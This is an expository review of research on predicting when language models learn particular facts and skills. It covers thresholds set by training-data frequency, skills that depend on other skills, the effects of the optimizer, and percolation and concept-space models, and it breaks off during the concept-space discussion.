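Developers typically mix a small amount of knowledge-dense text, such as Wikipedia, into much more web text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model can learn almost nothing from the smaller part. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text and trained models with 70 million parameters on different mixtures, each for 32 billion tokens.

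| Biographies as a share of training tokens | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4 percent. At a share of 20 percent, the researchers trained one model 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost nothing. The biographies contain about 15 million bits of facts, and the model had room for about 140 million at Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, so total capacity was not the problem. When the researchers increased the model's size at a fixed share, its score also jumped suddenly, from near zero to over 60 percent.

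The threshold can be sharp. Models with 410 million parameters, trained with biographies as 20 percent of the mixture, recalled 40 percent of the facts when the biographies covered 720,000 people but 1 percent when they covered 800,000. Each person appeared only 10 percent less often in the larger set. Few frequency counts of real text are accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating capacity as a budget. To get the lowest average loss, a model should spend each extra bit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. A bit spent on a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up, f. A bit spent on web text reduces the loss by an amount that depends on how much capacity the model already has. If the loss on web text above its floor is proportional to M^(-α), where M is the model's capacity, one more bit reduces it by an amount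 proportional to M^-(α+1). The fact is worth storing only if its frequency is above that level, so

f_threshold ∝ M^-(α+1)

A bigger model gains less from devoting more capacity to web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. If many facts are equally common, they all become worth storing at the same model size, which produces the jump. Michaud and colleagues' theory of quanta gives the same relation, because the rarest quantum that a network with N parameters learns has a frequency proportional to N^-(a+1), where a is the parameter exponent.

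To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, made some groups much more common than others, and mixed them into web text at a share of 1 percent. For each model size, they found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80 percent. They estimated α from the loss on web text alone and got 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283 for the threshold. The observed exponent was 1.152. For a model ten times as large, the formula predicts a threshold 19 times lower, while the fitted trend gives one 14 times lower.

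This result is impressive because the slope of an average loss curve does help predict when a model learns particular facts. Someone who had measured the threshold in one model could have predicted it in a model ten times larger to within about 35 percent. They would have needed that first measurement because the theory predicts only how the threshold changes with model size.

The evidence from ordinary facts is less precise. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency and estimated how popular a fact had to be before a model recalled it reliably. Across 30 published models, this threshold fell roughly as a power law in model size, and the same fit closely predicted the thresholds of OLMo models it had not included. They also used the fit to estimate GPT-4's size from the facts it recalled, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95 percent interval from 80 billion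 to 3.3 trillion.

Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be harder to see in real datasets, where facts vary in difficulty and have different thresholds. That may be why accuracy rose gradually in Kandpal and colleagues' results, which average over thousands of questions.

### Why small models lose rare tasks

The budget argument describes the best use of a model's capacity, but not how training leads to that use. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied what happens to a rare task during training. They started with small networks trained on 32 tasks at once, each depending on several input features.

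They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task, so a task's complexity matters as well as its frequency. Suppose one task makes up 1 percent of the data and its benefit is spread evenly over 20 features, while another makes up 0.1 percent and needs only one feature. If the total benefit per example is the same, each feature of the common task has a utility of 0.0005 and the rare task's single feature has a utility of 0.001. A small network would therefore learn the rarer task first.

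Huang and colleagues also found that small networks briefly learn rare tasks, then forget them. A batch with examples of a rare task makes the network slightly better at it, but updates for the common tasks undo the improvement before the next examples arrive. A large network has already learned most of what the common tasks require, so those updates are weaker, and it can build on what it learned from earlier examples of the rare task. The spacing of examples therefore matters. Small networks learned much less when the researchers held back a rare task for many steps and then supplied all the missing examples at once, even though the overall frequency was the same.

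They then repeated the test in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text, one that required comparing arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order and one that required adding them in modular arithmetic (which wraps around like a clock). Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and each model learned the more frequent tasks first. Performance on the comparison task got worse when the same number of examples arrived in widely spaced groups. Updates from ordinary text often affected the units that the task relied on in a model with 20 million parameters, but hardly did so in a model with a billion.

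This is good evidence that models learn in order of frequency when tasks are equally hard. But it also shows that a forecast needs the task's complexity, the model's size and the spacing of the examples, as well as their frequency. Complexity is probably the hardest of these to measure, and the researchers did not try to do so for tasks in natural text.

### What would one count for a skill?

One of the first attempts to link training-data frequency to a skill was *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). Razeghi and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and counted how often the numbers in each problem appeared in its training data. The model did better on problems with common numbers, including when it had to work out the operation from examples.

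If GPT-J had learned a general method of addition, it should have added rare numbers about as well as common ones, so the result suggests that it relied partly on patterns it had seen. But Razeghi and colleagues counted how often numbers appeared rather than how often they were added, and a number like 24 also appears in dates, prices and page references, which don't show a model how to add. Their count helps predict which sums a model will get right, but not when it will learn to add.

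A skill has no obvious string to search for. Addition helps predict the total on a restaurant bill, the score in a cricket report and the number of diners in a story where two more guests arrive, and these passages may have no words in common. Huang and colleagues chose invented tasks because natural ones take so many forms. As with alliteration, a text can also discuss a skill without using it, which makes it hard to interpret a count of documents about a behavior such as AI misbehavior.

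Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the examples themselves. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages, removed every document containing the word "slope" and added their own worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models learned this skill abruptly too, as the examples' share of the training data or the model size increased. In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60 percent accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are 10^60 possible lists, so it can't have memorized the answers. These experiments suggest that frequency thresholds apply to simple skills as well as facts, at least when every example has a similar format.

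Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how models represent relations such as "capital of", which are something between a fact and a skill. Models sometimes represent a relation linearly, meaning that one fixed calculation turns the internal representation of France into that of Paris, and the representation of Japan into that of Tokyo. The researchers tested whether editing a representation with this calculation changed the model's answer as expected, and compared the success rate with how often each pair of names appeared in the same stretch of training text.

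The correlation was 0.82, higher than for the frequency of either name alone. The linear calculation worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. But a model can answer questions correctly below these thresholds. The larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, even though each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average and the linear calculation worked for just 44 percent of the stars. The number of times a pair appears together may therefore predict the behavior poorly even when it predicts the internal structure well.

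### Share or count?

A fact that appears 1,000 times in 100 billion tokens makes up ten times as large a share of the training data as one that appears 1,000 times in a trillion. The simple threshold formula gives the same result for both because it depends only on the number of examples a model has seen.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting passages, biographies and test questions into web text up to 256 times each, then training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models memorized the inserted text better in the smaller training set, so the text's share of the training data mattered. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding about long gaps between examples.

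Other results suggest that the number of occurrences in the training data is the better predictor. In Merullo and colleagues' study, relations that passed the threshold had reliable linear representations, whether they reached it within the first 41 billion tokens or took up to 2 trillion. Researchers also reported in 2025 that a near-constant number of documents can instill a behavior in models of different sizes.

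Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest how both could be right. When biographies made up more than 40 percent of the mixture, halving their share roughly doubled the training time needed to learn them, so the number of exposures stayed about the same. At lower shares, the required time rose much faster. At 25 percent, it was nearly three times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted. The number of exposures may therefore determine when a model learns something whose share is above some threshold, while the share determines whether the model learns it at all. In that case, a forecast based on a fixed number of exposures would be accurate above the threshold but would predict learning much too early near it.

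None of the studies below published a prediction, before training a model, of when it would learn a particular fact or skill. Gu and colleagues came closest, because they derived their exponent without using any results on the biographies.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Strength of the prediction | Made before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents that mention both subject and answer | Accuracy rose from 25% to over 55% between 10 and 10,000 documents | No |
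| *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* | Paragraphs that mention both, adjusted for how common each is | Explained 84% to 86% of variation, probably in group averages | Inputs only |
| Smith and colleagues | Scholarly works on a topic | Explained 60% of variation, together with model size | No |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Exposures to each fact | 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures, 2 at 1,000 | No |
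| Gu and colleagues | Each fact's share of the training data | Threshold exponent of 1.283 predicted, 1.152 observed | No, but derived from a separate loss curve |
| Huang and colleagues | Frequency of inserted tasks | Predicted the order of learning, but no dates | Order only |
| Wei and colleagues | Copies of inserted text, relative to all training text | Same number of copies memorized better in a smaller dataset | No |
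| Razeghi and colleagues | Appearances of the numbers in a problem | Strong correlation with accuracy | No |
| Merullo and colleagues | Joint appearances of two names | Correlation of 0.82 with linear representations | No |

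## What happens to the forecast when one skill depends on another?

A frequency ranking gives the order in which a network learns skills only if no skill depends on another. For example, adding up a restaurant bill written in French requires both arithmetic and French number words. If the training text contained many such bills but little other French, the network would still have to learn the number words, the rarer skill, before it could learn to add up the bills.

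### A worked example

Suppose that a network needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn any skill (all the numbers here are invented). Skill 1 comes up once in 10 million training tokens and skill 2 once in 100 million, so the network learns them after 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. Skill 3 needs both. If p1, p2 and p3 are the three frequencies, the onset of skill 3 from frequency alone is

1,000 / p3

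If examples of skill 3 teach the network nothing until it has learned the other two, the onset is

1,000 / (the smaller of p1 and p2) + 1,000 / p3

| How often skill 3 comes up | Onset from frequency alone | Onset after its prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion |
| Once in 100 million | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Once in 20 million | 20 billion | 120 billion |

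When skill 3 is rare, waiting for the prerequisites adds only 10 percent to the total wait, much less than the likely error in any frequency count. When skill 3 is common, the frequency forecast is six times too early and wrongly puts skill 3 ahead of skill 2. Counting examples of skill 3 more carefully wouldn't help, since most of the wait is for skill 2.

The last row is possible even though every example of skill 3 also calls for skill 2, because use frequency counts only the tokens on which a skill improves prediction. Doing half of a calculation may not improve the prediction at all. For example, reading the prices on a French bill doesn't give you the total if you can't add.

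### Parity tasks that build on one another

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) builds this kind of dependence into the artificial parity task from 2023. In the new version, called compositional multitask sparse parity, an example can involve several subtasks instead of one, and the network must give the parity of all their bits together. Examples with one subtask are called atomic, and those with several are called composite.

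In the main experiment, each of four atomic subtasks used its own four bits, and the composite task used all 16. The researchers trained 40 networks on equal amounts of all five tasks, and 27 of them learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. They then trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, even though these networks received five times as many composite examples as the first 40.

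A likely explanation is that the networks compute the four atomic parities in one layer and combine them in the next, so they never have to learn a 16-bit parity directly. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite task faster and more reliably than networks with one. But atomic examples also helped the networks with one hidden layer, so this can't be the whole explanation.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two 2-bit parities and a 4-bit parity that used the same four bits, with all three tasks equally common. The network began to learn the 4-bit parity right after it had mastered the other two. As a control, the researchers replaced the 4-bit parity with one that used four unrelated bits, which the network took much longer to learn. The extra difficulty of a 4-bit parity therefore can't explain the timing, and the network must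 have made some use of the two parities it had already learned.

These results are a problem for a forecast based on frequency. In the experiment with five equally common tasks, ranking the tasks by frequency gives a tie, but the networks learned the atomic tasks first. In the other experiment, the composite task made up all the training data, and no network learned it. The learning threshold for a skill evidently depends on what else the network has learned, so researchers can't measure it once, in isolation, and reuse it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark caution that their task is fairly contrived and that effects this strong may not occur in real data.

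Minniti and colleagues include the dependence in the forecast itself. In their theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to

conditional complexity / use frequency

Conditional complexity is how hard a skill is to learn given what the network already knows. Computing x^8 is hard to learn from scratch, but a network that can square a number only has to do it three times in a row.

Another experiment tested how strictly networks follow prerequisites, using "parent" tasks and "child" tasks built on them. When each child task was 1.1 times as common as its parent, the networks learned none of the 96 child tasks before the parent. When it was twice as common, they learned 7 before the parent, and when it was five times as common, they learned 73. Networks could skip a prerequisite here because each child task involved no more than four bits, so a network with enough examples could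 learn it directly. Learning a parity of 16 bits directly is much harder. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was almost inversely proportional to frequency, and each extra level added only about 14 percent to the learning time.

So a forecaster needs to know both that one skill builds on another and how hard the dependent skill would be to learn without the prerequisite. Minniti and colleagues have not tried to measure that difficulty for natural language.

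### The Domino and Geometry models

One skill can also delay another that has no logical connection to it. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Progress on it was slow until the network had finished learning the common task. The researchers call this the Domino effect and trace it partly to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.

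The Geometry model assumes that each skill corresponds to a direction in parameter space. The network's level at a skill is how far training has moved the parameters in that direction. Each skill contributes to the loss separately, in proportion to its frequency. If there are more skills than parameters, the directions overlap, and learning one skill can help or harm another.

With plain gradient descent, a skill one-tenth as common takes about ten times as long to learn in this model, as the theory of quanta assumes. The optimizer SignGD gives a different result because it moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. The common skill determines nearly all of those directions until the network has learned it. The network then learns the rare skill at full speed, so it has learned both in about twice the time the common skill takes alone, however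 rare the other is. Adam, an optimizer often used for language models, gave results in between.

The Domino model is a simplified version. It assumes that each skill is far more common than the next, that the network learns them strictly one at a time, and that each takes the same number of steps, t0. The predictions then differ from those of the theory of quanta, in which the k-th skill has a frequency proportional to k^-(a+1):

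| | Theory of quanta | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to learn the k-th skill | ∝ k^(a+1) | ∝ k |
| Skills learned after S steps | ∝ S^(1/(a+1)) | S/t0 |
| Loss above the floor | ∝ S^(-a/(a+1)) | ∝ S^(-a) |
| Exponent for steps if a is 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Extra time for a skill one-tenth as common, if a is 0.35 | 10 times as long | 5.5 times as long |

In the Domino model, the exponents for steps and parameters are equal, which is close to the refitted Chinchilla curve (0.37 and 0.35). But the model's assumption about frequencies is doubtful for language. With an a of 0.35, the thousandth skill is only about 0.1 percent more common than the next, so it's hard to see why a network would finish one before starting the other. In the Geometry model, the strict sequence held only for the first few skills and when frequencies fell steeply.

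The Geometry model also gives different exponents. If frequencies are proportional to 1/k, so that a is 0, the other two models predict an exponent of zero, but the Geometry model gave a parameter exponent of about 0.34, the same as the original Chinchilla fit. When Liu and colleagues trained real networks on the 2023 parity task, the exponents changed with the optimizer's settings. The best settings tended to give exponents between those predicted by the theory of quanta and the Domino model. So even for independent skills, when a network learns each one depends on the optimizer as well as on frequency.

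Liu and colleagues can also simulate any network of prerequisites they specify. In one simulation, the most common skill needed a rarer one, which needed the rarest of all, and the model learned the rarest skill first and the most common last. But the researchers have not solved the harder problem of working out the prerequisites from a real model's learning curves.

### Combinations that never appear in the training text

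Some combinations of skills may not appear in the training data. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, which is more than the number of tokens in DCLM-Pool. A forecast that divides by use frequency would give no date for most of these combinations, because their frequency in the data would be zero.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that models can learn combinations of skills almost as fast as single skills. They define competence on a skill as the share of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly about texts that require the skill. Competence on a pair of skills is the same share for texts that require both.

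The argument assumes a scaling law in which increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the loss above the floor. It also assumes that each text requires a random set of independently drawn skills, and that errors on the questions closely track the loss above the floor.

Suppose a model makes serious mistakes on 10 percent of texts, and a tenfold increase in scale reduces this to 5 percent. If the texts are joined at random in pairs, the larger model makes mistakes on at most 10 percent of the joined texts, which is no more than the smaller model's rate on single texts. If each original text required eight random skills, a joined text requires 16, which can be treated as eight random pairs. The larger model is therefore guaranteed the same competence on pairs of skills that the smaller model was guaranteed on single skills. Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee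 for combinations of four skills.

The forecast depends mostly on skills being mixed at random, which ignores the possibility that one skill requires another. Arora and Goyal leave such hierarchy to future work. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds levels of skill and calculates a model's performance at each level from its performance at the level below.

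A more serious limitation for forecasting is that the guarantee covers most combinations but doesn't identify which ones. A model could master every atomic parity, fail completely on the composite one and still satisfy the theorem, as long as the composite task was one of the permitted exceptions. The theorem therefore gives some information about how general a model's abilities are, but it can't predict when a particular ability will appear.

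There is some evidence that large models do combine skills in new ways. In a test called Skill-Mix, a model must write a short paragraph that demonstrates several given language skills. Arora (2024) reports in lecture slides that GPT-4 often succeeded with five skills, and estimates that its training text was unlikely to contain those combinations with the same topic. Smaller models struggled with the test, according to Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*

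### The order of learning in real language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn skills in a consistent order during pretraining, an idea they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, changing "run" to "running", naming a country's capital and doing arithmetic. Another 38 tasks combined simple ones, for example by asking for the French translation of a word in capital letters.

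The tests used models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. They covered about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the whole run if it was shorter. A task's onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80 percent.

The models learned the skills in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, grammatical changes such as plurals, and then translation, with harder reasoning and many composite tasks near the end. Over 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 (1 would be an identical order). Even Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models trained on very different mixtures of ordinary text and code, had a correlation of 0.87. This could mean that difficulty and prerequisites matter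 more than frequency, or that these simple tasks have similar frequency rankings in both mixtures. The study didn't count how often each task came up in the training data, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The agreement also depends on how one defines an onset. When Liu, Sun and colleagues used half of each model's own best score as the pass mark, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was only 0.09. They note that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score very early. That is a good reason to prefer a fixed mark, but it may also make the order look more stable than it is. Tasks a model never learned were grouped together at the end of its ranking, so two models can agree partly because the same tasks were too hard for both.

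Composite tasks usually appeared no earlier than any of their component tasks, as happened in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite task appeared before one component, and in 3 it appeared before both. All 3 involved finding a first letter, where a model may be able to guess the answer without doing every step.

This pattern is weaker evidence for prerequisites than it seems. Errors compound across steps, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' five-digit sums, so a model that gets each of two steps right 85 percent of the time might get the whole task right only 72 percent of the time. It would then have passed the 80 percent mark on each step but not on the whole task, even if it never needed one skill to learn another. With only about 20 checkpoints per model, some of the 54 cases may also be ties.

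### Does a stable order give a date?

Liu, Sun and colleagues also predicted entire learning curves from the models' internal representations. For each task, they averaged a model's internal activity over prompts that it answered correctly to get a list of numbers called a function vector. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors.

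Over 26 composite tasks, the predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted curve for translating from French to English in capitals was off by less than 2 percentage points on average, but the typical error across models was 7 to 20 points. The error rose by an average of 13.5 points when the predictions used only the curves of simple tasks, so a model's curves for the parts were much less useful than its curves for other combinations.

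The share of variation explained can also make the predicted timing look more accurate than it was. It is a squared correlation, which measures whether two curves have the same shape and is unaffected by a constant gap between them. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model it was 81 percent, but the predicted accuracy was off by 14 points on average. An error that large could easily move the predicted checkpoint at which a task passes 80 percent.

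More importantly, these predictions are retrospective. They use the other tasks' scores from the same training run, and computing a function vector for the task being predicted requires a model that can already do that task. The study is good evidence that models learn skills in a similar order, but the timing varied between models, and the method can't predict it before training. A developer could use the order to notice that a model is learning a skill unusually early. To predict how many more tokens the next skill will take, they would still need its frequency, its learning threshold given what the model already knows, and a calibration for the optimizer.

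## Can percolation and concept-space models predict a sudden onset?

The onset of a skill may depend on one particular prerequisite, or on many small pieces of knowledge joining up. Percolation theory, a branch of physics, describes how random connections join separate pieces together.

Suppose someone scatters 1,000 buttons on a floor and ties random pairs together with thread. After 250 threads, the largest bunch has about a dozen buttons. After 750, it has about 580. The change begins near 500 threads, when the average button has one thread. Below that point, following the threads from any button soon leads to a dead end, but above it each new button leads on average to more than one other, so the trail can reach a large share of the buttons. Physicists call a connected bunch a cluster. The percolation threshold is the density of random links at which small clusters join into one that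 spans the system.

### An artificial language

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, used this idea to predict when a small transformer would learn which words belong together. They invented a language with 900 entities, which act as nouns, and 18,000 properties. They divided these into 10 classes, each with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, and any property in a class suits any entity in the same class. In English, for example, a plum or a pear can be ripe or bruised, while a dentist or a lawyer can be retired or left-handed. The training text paired each entity with only about 15 percent of the properties that suit it, so the transformer had to infer the rest.

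Ordinary sentences made up 80 percent of the training examples. The others were exercises in unscrambling a sentence or writing one that contained given words.

After about 100 training steps, the network wrote mostly grammatical sentences. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs, and its score rose from almost zero to almost perfect. Soon afterward it became much better at unscrambling sentences that required only grammar and verbs, but it still chose properties little better than chance (10 percent with 10 classes). At about 10,000 steps it began to improve at properties too, eventually choosing a suitable one 30 to 35 percent of the time. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorized pairs could explain a score of at most 20 percent when this phase began, so the network was probably inferring pairs it had never seen.

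Scores that gave partial credit changed at the same points, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain these changes. Lubana and colleagues use the word "emergence" only for cases like this, in which performance on several tasks improves together because the network has learned a structure the tasks share.

### Where the square root comes from

A percolation model links an entity to a property whenever the two appear together in the training text. If the text describes plums as ripe, pears as ripe and pears as bruised, a chain of three links runs from "plum" to "bruised", and the neural network could infer that plums can be bruised. Once such chains join most of a class into one cluster, the neural network could in principle infer nearly all the pairs it hasn't seen.

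Suppose the text has shown each possible pair with probability q. An entity then has links to about q × (number of properties) properties, and each of those leads to about q × (number of entities) other entities. Two steps along a chain therefore multiply the number of entities by

q² × entities × properties

The cluster keeps growing if this is more than 1, so the threshold is q = 1/√(entities × properties). Multiplying by the number of possible pairs gives the number of links needed:

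links at the threshold = √(entities × properties)

For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the percolation threshold is about 400 links, which is roughly the square root of the 162,000 possible links. Each training step supplies roughly the same number of entity-property pairs, so the number of steps before onset should also be proportional to the square root of the number of possible links.

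Lubana and colleagues tested this by varying the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. They plotted the network's scores against the number of training steps divided by the square root of the number of properties. If the theory is right, the curves should all turn upward at the same point. The curves did so for the type checks, which measure whether the network chooses suitable properties when it writes freely. The result held when the researchers doubled the number of entities or cut the number of classes to two. The onsets for grammar and verbs didn't move, as expected if neither depends on these properties.

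This is a success because the exponent of 0.5 comes from the mathematics of random links, not from a fit to earlier onsets. But when the task was to unscramble sentences about the same properties, the onset grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when there were 1,800 entities. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, though they suspect an interaction with other things the network is learning.

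| Behavior | Exponent | Delay with four times as many properties |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing suitable properties | 0.5 | 2 times as long |
| Unscrambling, 900 entities | 1.5 | 8 times as long |
| Unscrambling, 1,800 entities | Nearly 2 | Nearly 16 times as long |

If both behaviors began at step 10,000 in the 900-entity language, quadrupling the properties would delay unscrambling to step 80,000 and the other behavior to step 20,000. Applying the square-root rule to unscrambling would predict it four times too early. Quadrupling is beyond the tested range, in which the largest vocabulary had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest. Over that range, an exponent of 0.5 delays onset by a factor of 1.6, and an exponent of 1.5 by a factor of 4.2.

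The exponent for unscrambling also depends on the measure. It was about 0.5 for how highly the network ranked the correct property, 1.5 for accuracy and 2 for the likelihood of the whole correct sentence. A forecast for unscrambling would therefore need to specify the measure.

### The right exponent and the wrong date

The square-root rule is much better at predicting how an onset moves when the vocabulary changes than at predicting the step at which it occurs. Each step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of which described an entity, so the network received around 32 pairs per step. The 10 classes together need about 4,000 pairs to reach the threshold. If one exposure to each pair were enough, the network would have reached it within about 130 steps, not 10,000.

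The network may need several exposures to a pair before it learns the link. In a separate estimate, Lubana and colleagues assume at least four. By a rough calculation, that would put the threshold at about 7,300 steps, much closer to the observed onset. But it would also raise the predicted exponent to about 0.85, because repeats of the same pair become rarer as the vocabulary grows. Assuming one exposure gives the right exponent, but neither assumption predicts both the exponent and the onset correctly. A forecaster would therefore have to observe one onset first and use the theory only to predict how it shifts.

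Percolation also predicts that a score should start to climb at the threshold without jumping, because just past that point the largest cluster grows in proportion to the number of extra links. The scores for properties did roughly that. The most sudden change in the experiment came at step 1,000, when the network learned the verbs, and Lubana and colleagues offer no formula for when this happens. The comparison with percolation is also exact only for a network that can follow chains of any length, which a two-layer transformer probably can't do.

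### Percolation in the data

Brill uses percolation for a different purpose. In Brill's theory, every possible input is a point on a grid with many dimensions, and two neighboring points are linked if the same rule gives the right answer for both. These links belong to the data and never change, whereas Lubana and colleagues' links build up as the network trains.

When links are scarce, the inputs form many separate clusters, each with its own rule, and learning one of these rules is like learning a quantum. When links are common, one cluster dominates and the network has to approximate a single surface, as in the geometric theories. The model therefore covers both quanta and surfaces, with the percolation threshold separating the two regimes. On a grid with 100 dimensions, where each point has 200 neighbors, the threshold is a link probability of 1/199.

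Brill suspects that real datasets are close to the threshold. Far below it, inputs have so little in common that a network could only memorize them, and far above it, the surface has so many dimensions that learning would be extremely slow. People presumably don't collect either kind of data for training. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how close ordinary text is to the threshold.

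The use frequencies come from the sizes of the clusters. At the threshold, with six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(-5/2). A cluster of size s contains s points, so the chance that a random point belongs to a cluster of that size is proportional to s^(-3/2), and the chance that it belongs to one at least that large is proportional to s^(-1/2). Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this last quantity:

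k ∝ s^(-1/2), and so s ∝ k^(-2)

In the theory of quanta, use frequencies fall as k^-(a+1), so a is 1.

The step in Brill's derivation that ranks clusters by size is doubtful. A cluster's rank k is the number of clusters at least as large, and counting each cluster once makes k proportional to s^(-3/2), where s is the cluster's size. Cluster sizes would then fall only as k^(-2/3), but the theory of quanta needs frequencies that fall faster than 1/k. Brill's result does hold if clusters enter the dataset with probability proportional to their size. He generated his test data that way, so his tests couldn't have revealed the problem.

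The dimension of a cluster is better supported. At the threshold, a cluster branches like a tree, and its branches follow random paths through the grid. A random walk of t steps typically ends about √t from its start, so a cluster of radius R has branches about R² steps long. A random tree with branches of that length has about (R²)², or R⁴, points. The number of points in a d-dimensional object grows as R^d, so the cluster's dimension is 4.

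For ReLU networks, the geometric exponent, 4/d, is then 1, the same as the skill exponent. Apart from slowly varying corrections, Brill predicts an exponent of 1 for model capacity and a/(a+1), or 0.5, for data.

### Testing Brill's version

Brill tested these ideas on simulated clusters of 300 to 30 million points. He used a method that predicts each answer from the nearest training example, rather than a neural network, and gave it a complete map of every cluster. The method's geometric exponent is 2/d, or 0.5. The measured losses over 50 random datasets matched the predicted curves well.

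The individual clusters are more informative about onsets. Error on a cluster stayed flat until the method had seen enough examples from it, then fell gradually. The number of examples needed ranged from 1 to about 20, even though the same random process generated every cluster. A forecast that used one threshold for all clusters could therefore be wrong by a large factor, even if their frequencies were known exactly.

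In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) then trained neural networks on percolation data. They organized each cluster into a hierarchy of smaller clusters, with a hidden number at every level, and made the correct answer for a point depend on all the hidden numbers above it. They started with 2 million points, filtered them, set some aside for testing, and trained a network on the rest. The network explained 88 percent of the variation in the answers. They could also recover the hidden numbers more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw inputs. These experiments tested what a trained network represents, not when it learned each part. The data contain no tokens and no skills built from other skills.

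Brill's predicted exponents, 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data, are far from those of real language models. The Chinchilla fits give 0.34 or 0.35 for parameters and 0.28 or 0.37 for data. Halving the loss above the floor would take twice as many parameters at an exponent of 1, but about seven times as many at 0.35. Brill points out that a network's capacity may not be proportional to its number of parameters, and if it is proportional to width instead, the predicted parameter exponent for Chinchilla falls to 0.387, close to the measured values. He also treats his exponents as limits that better training might approach. Both suggestions are reasonable, but if both are allowed, few results would count against the theory.

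Even if the exponents were right, the theory would give little reason to expect jumps. A network learns many clusters in parallel and improves at each one gradually. Brill notes that an ability depending on a single quantum might not show a noticeable discontinuity.

### Multiplying the parts

Sudden onsets can also occur when a task combines a few concepts that a network learns at different rates. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023). Their images varied in shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). They trained the model on four of the eight combinations and tested whether it could produce the other four on request.

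Okawa and colleagues measure a new combination's distance from the training data by counting the attributes that differ from the nearest training combination. The model first learned to reproduce its training combinations, then those that differed in one attribute, and then the one that differed in two.

Like the five-digit sums, a picture counts as correct only if every part is correct. The score is the product of the probabilities of getting each of the three attributes right, so slow progress on the last attribute can look like a sudden new ability.

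To use this multiplication, a forecaster would need a forecast for each attribute. Okawa and colleagues found that when a concept was rare in the training data, the model needed considerably more training to use it in new combinations. They warn against applying their results directly to large models.

### Concept signal

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tracked the same kind of model in a "concept space", where each axis measures how accurately the model produces one concept, such as color or size. The model traces a path through this space as it trains.

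In their main experiment, Park and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then tested whether it could draw a small blue circle. They varied how strongly each concept affected the picture, for example by making the red and blue more or less alike. They call this strength the concept signal, |∂G/∂z|, which is the rate at which the picture G changes as the concept z changes.

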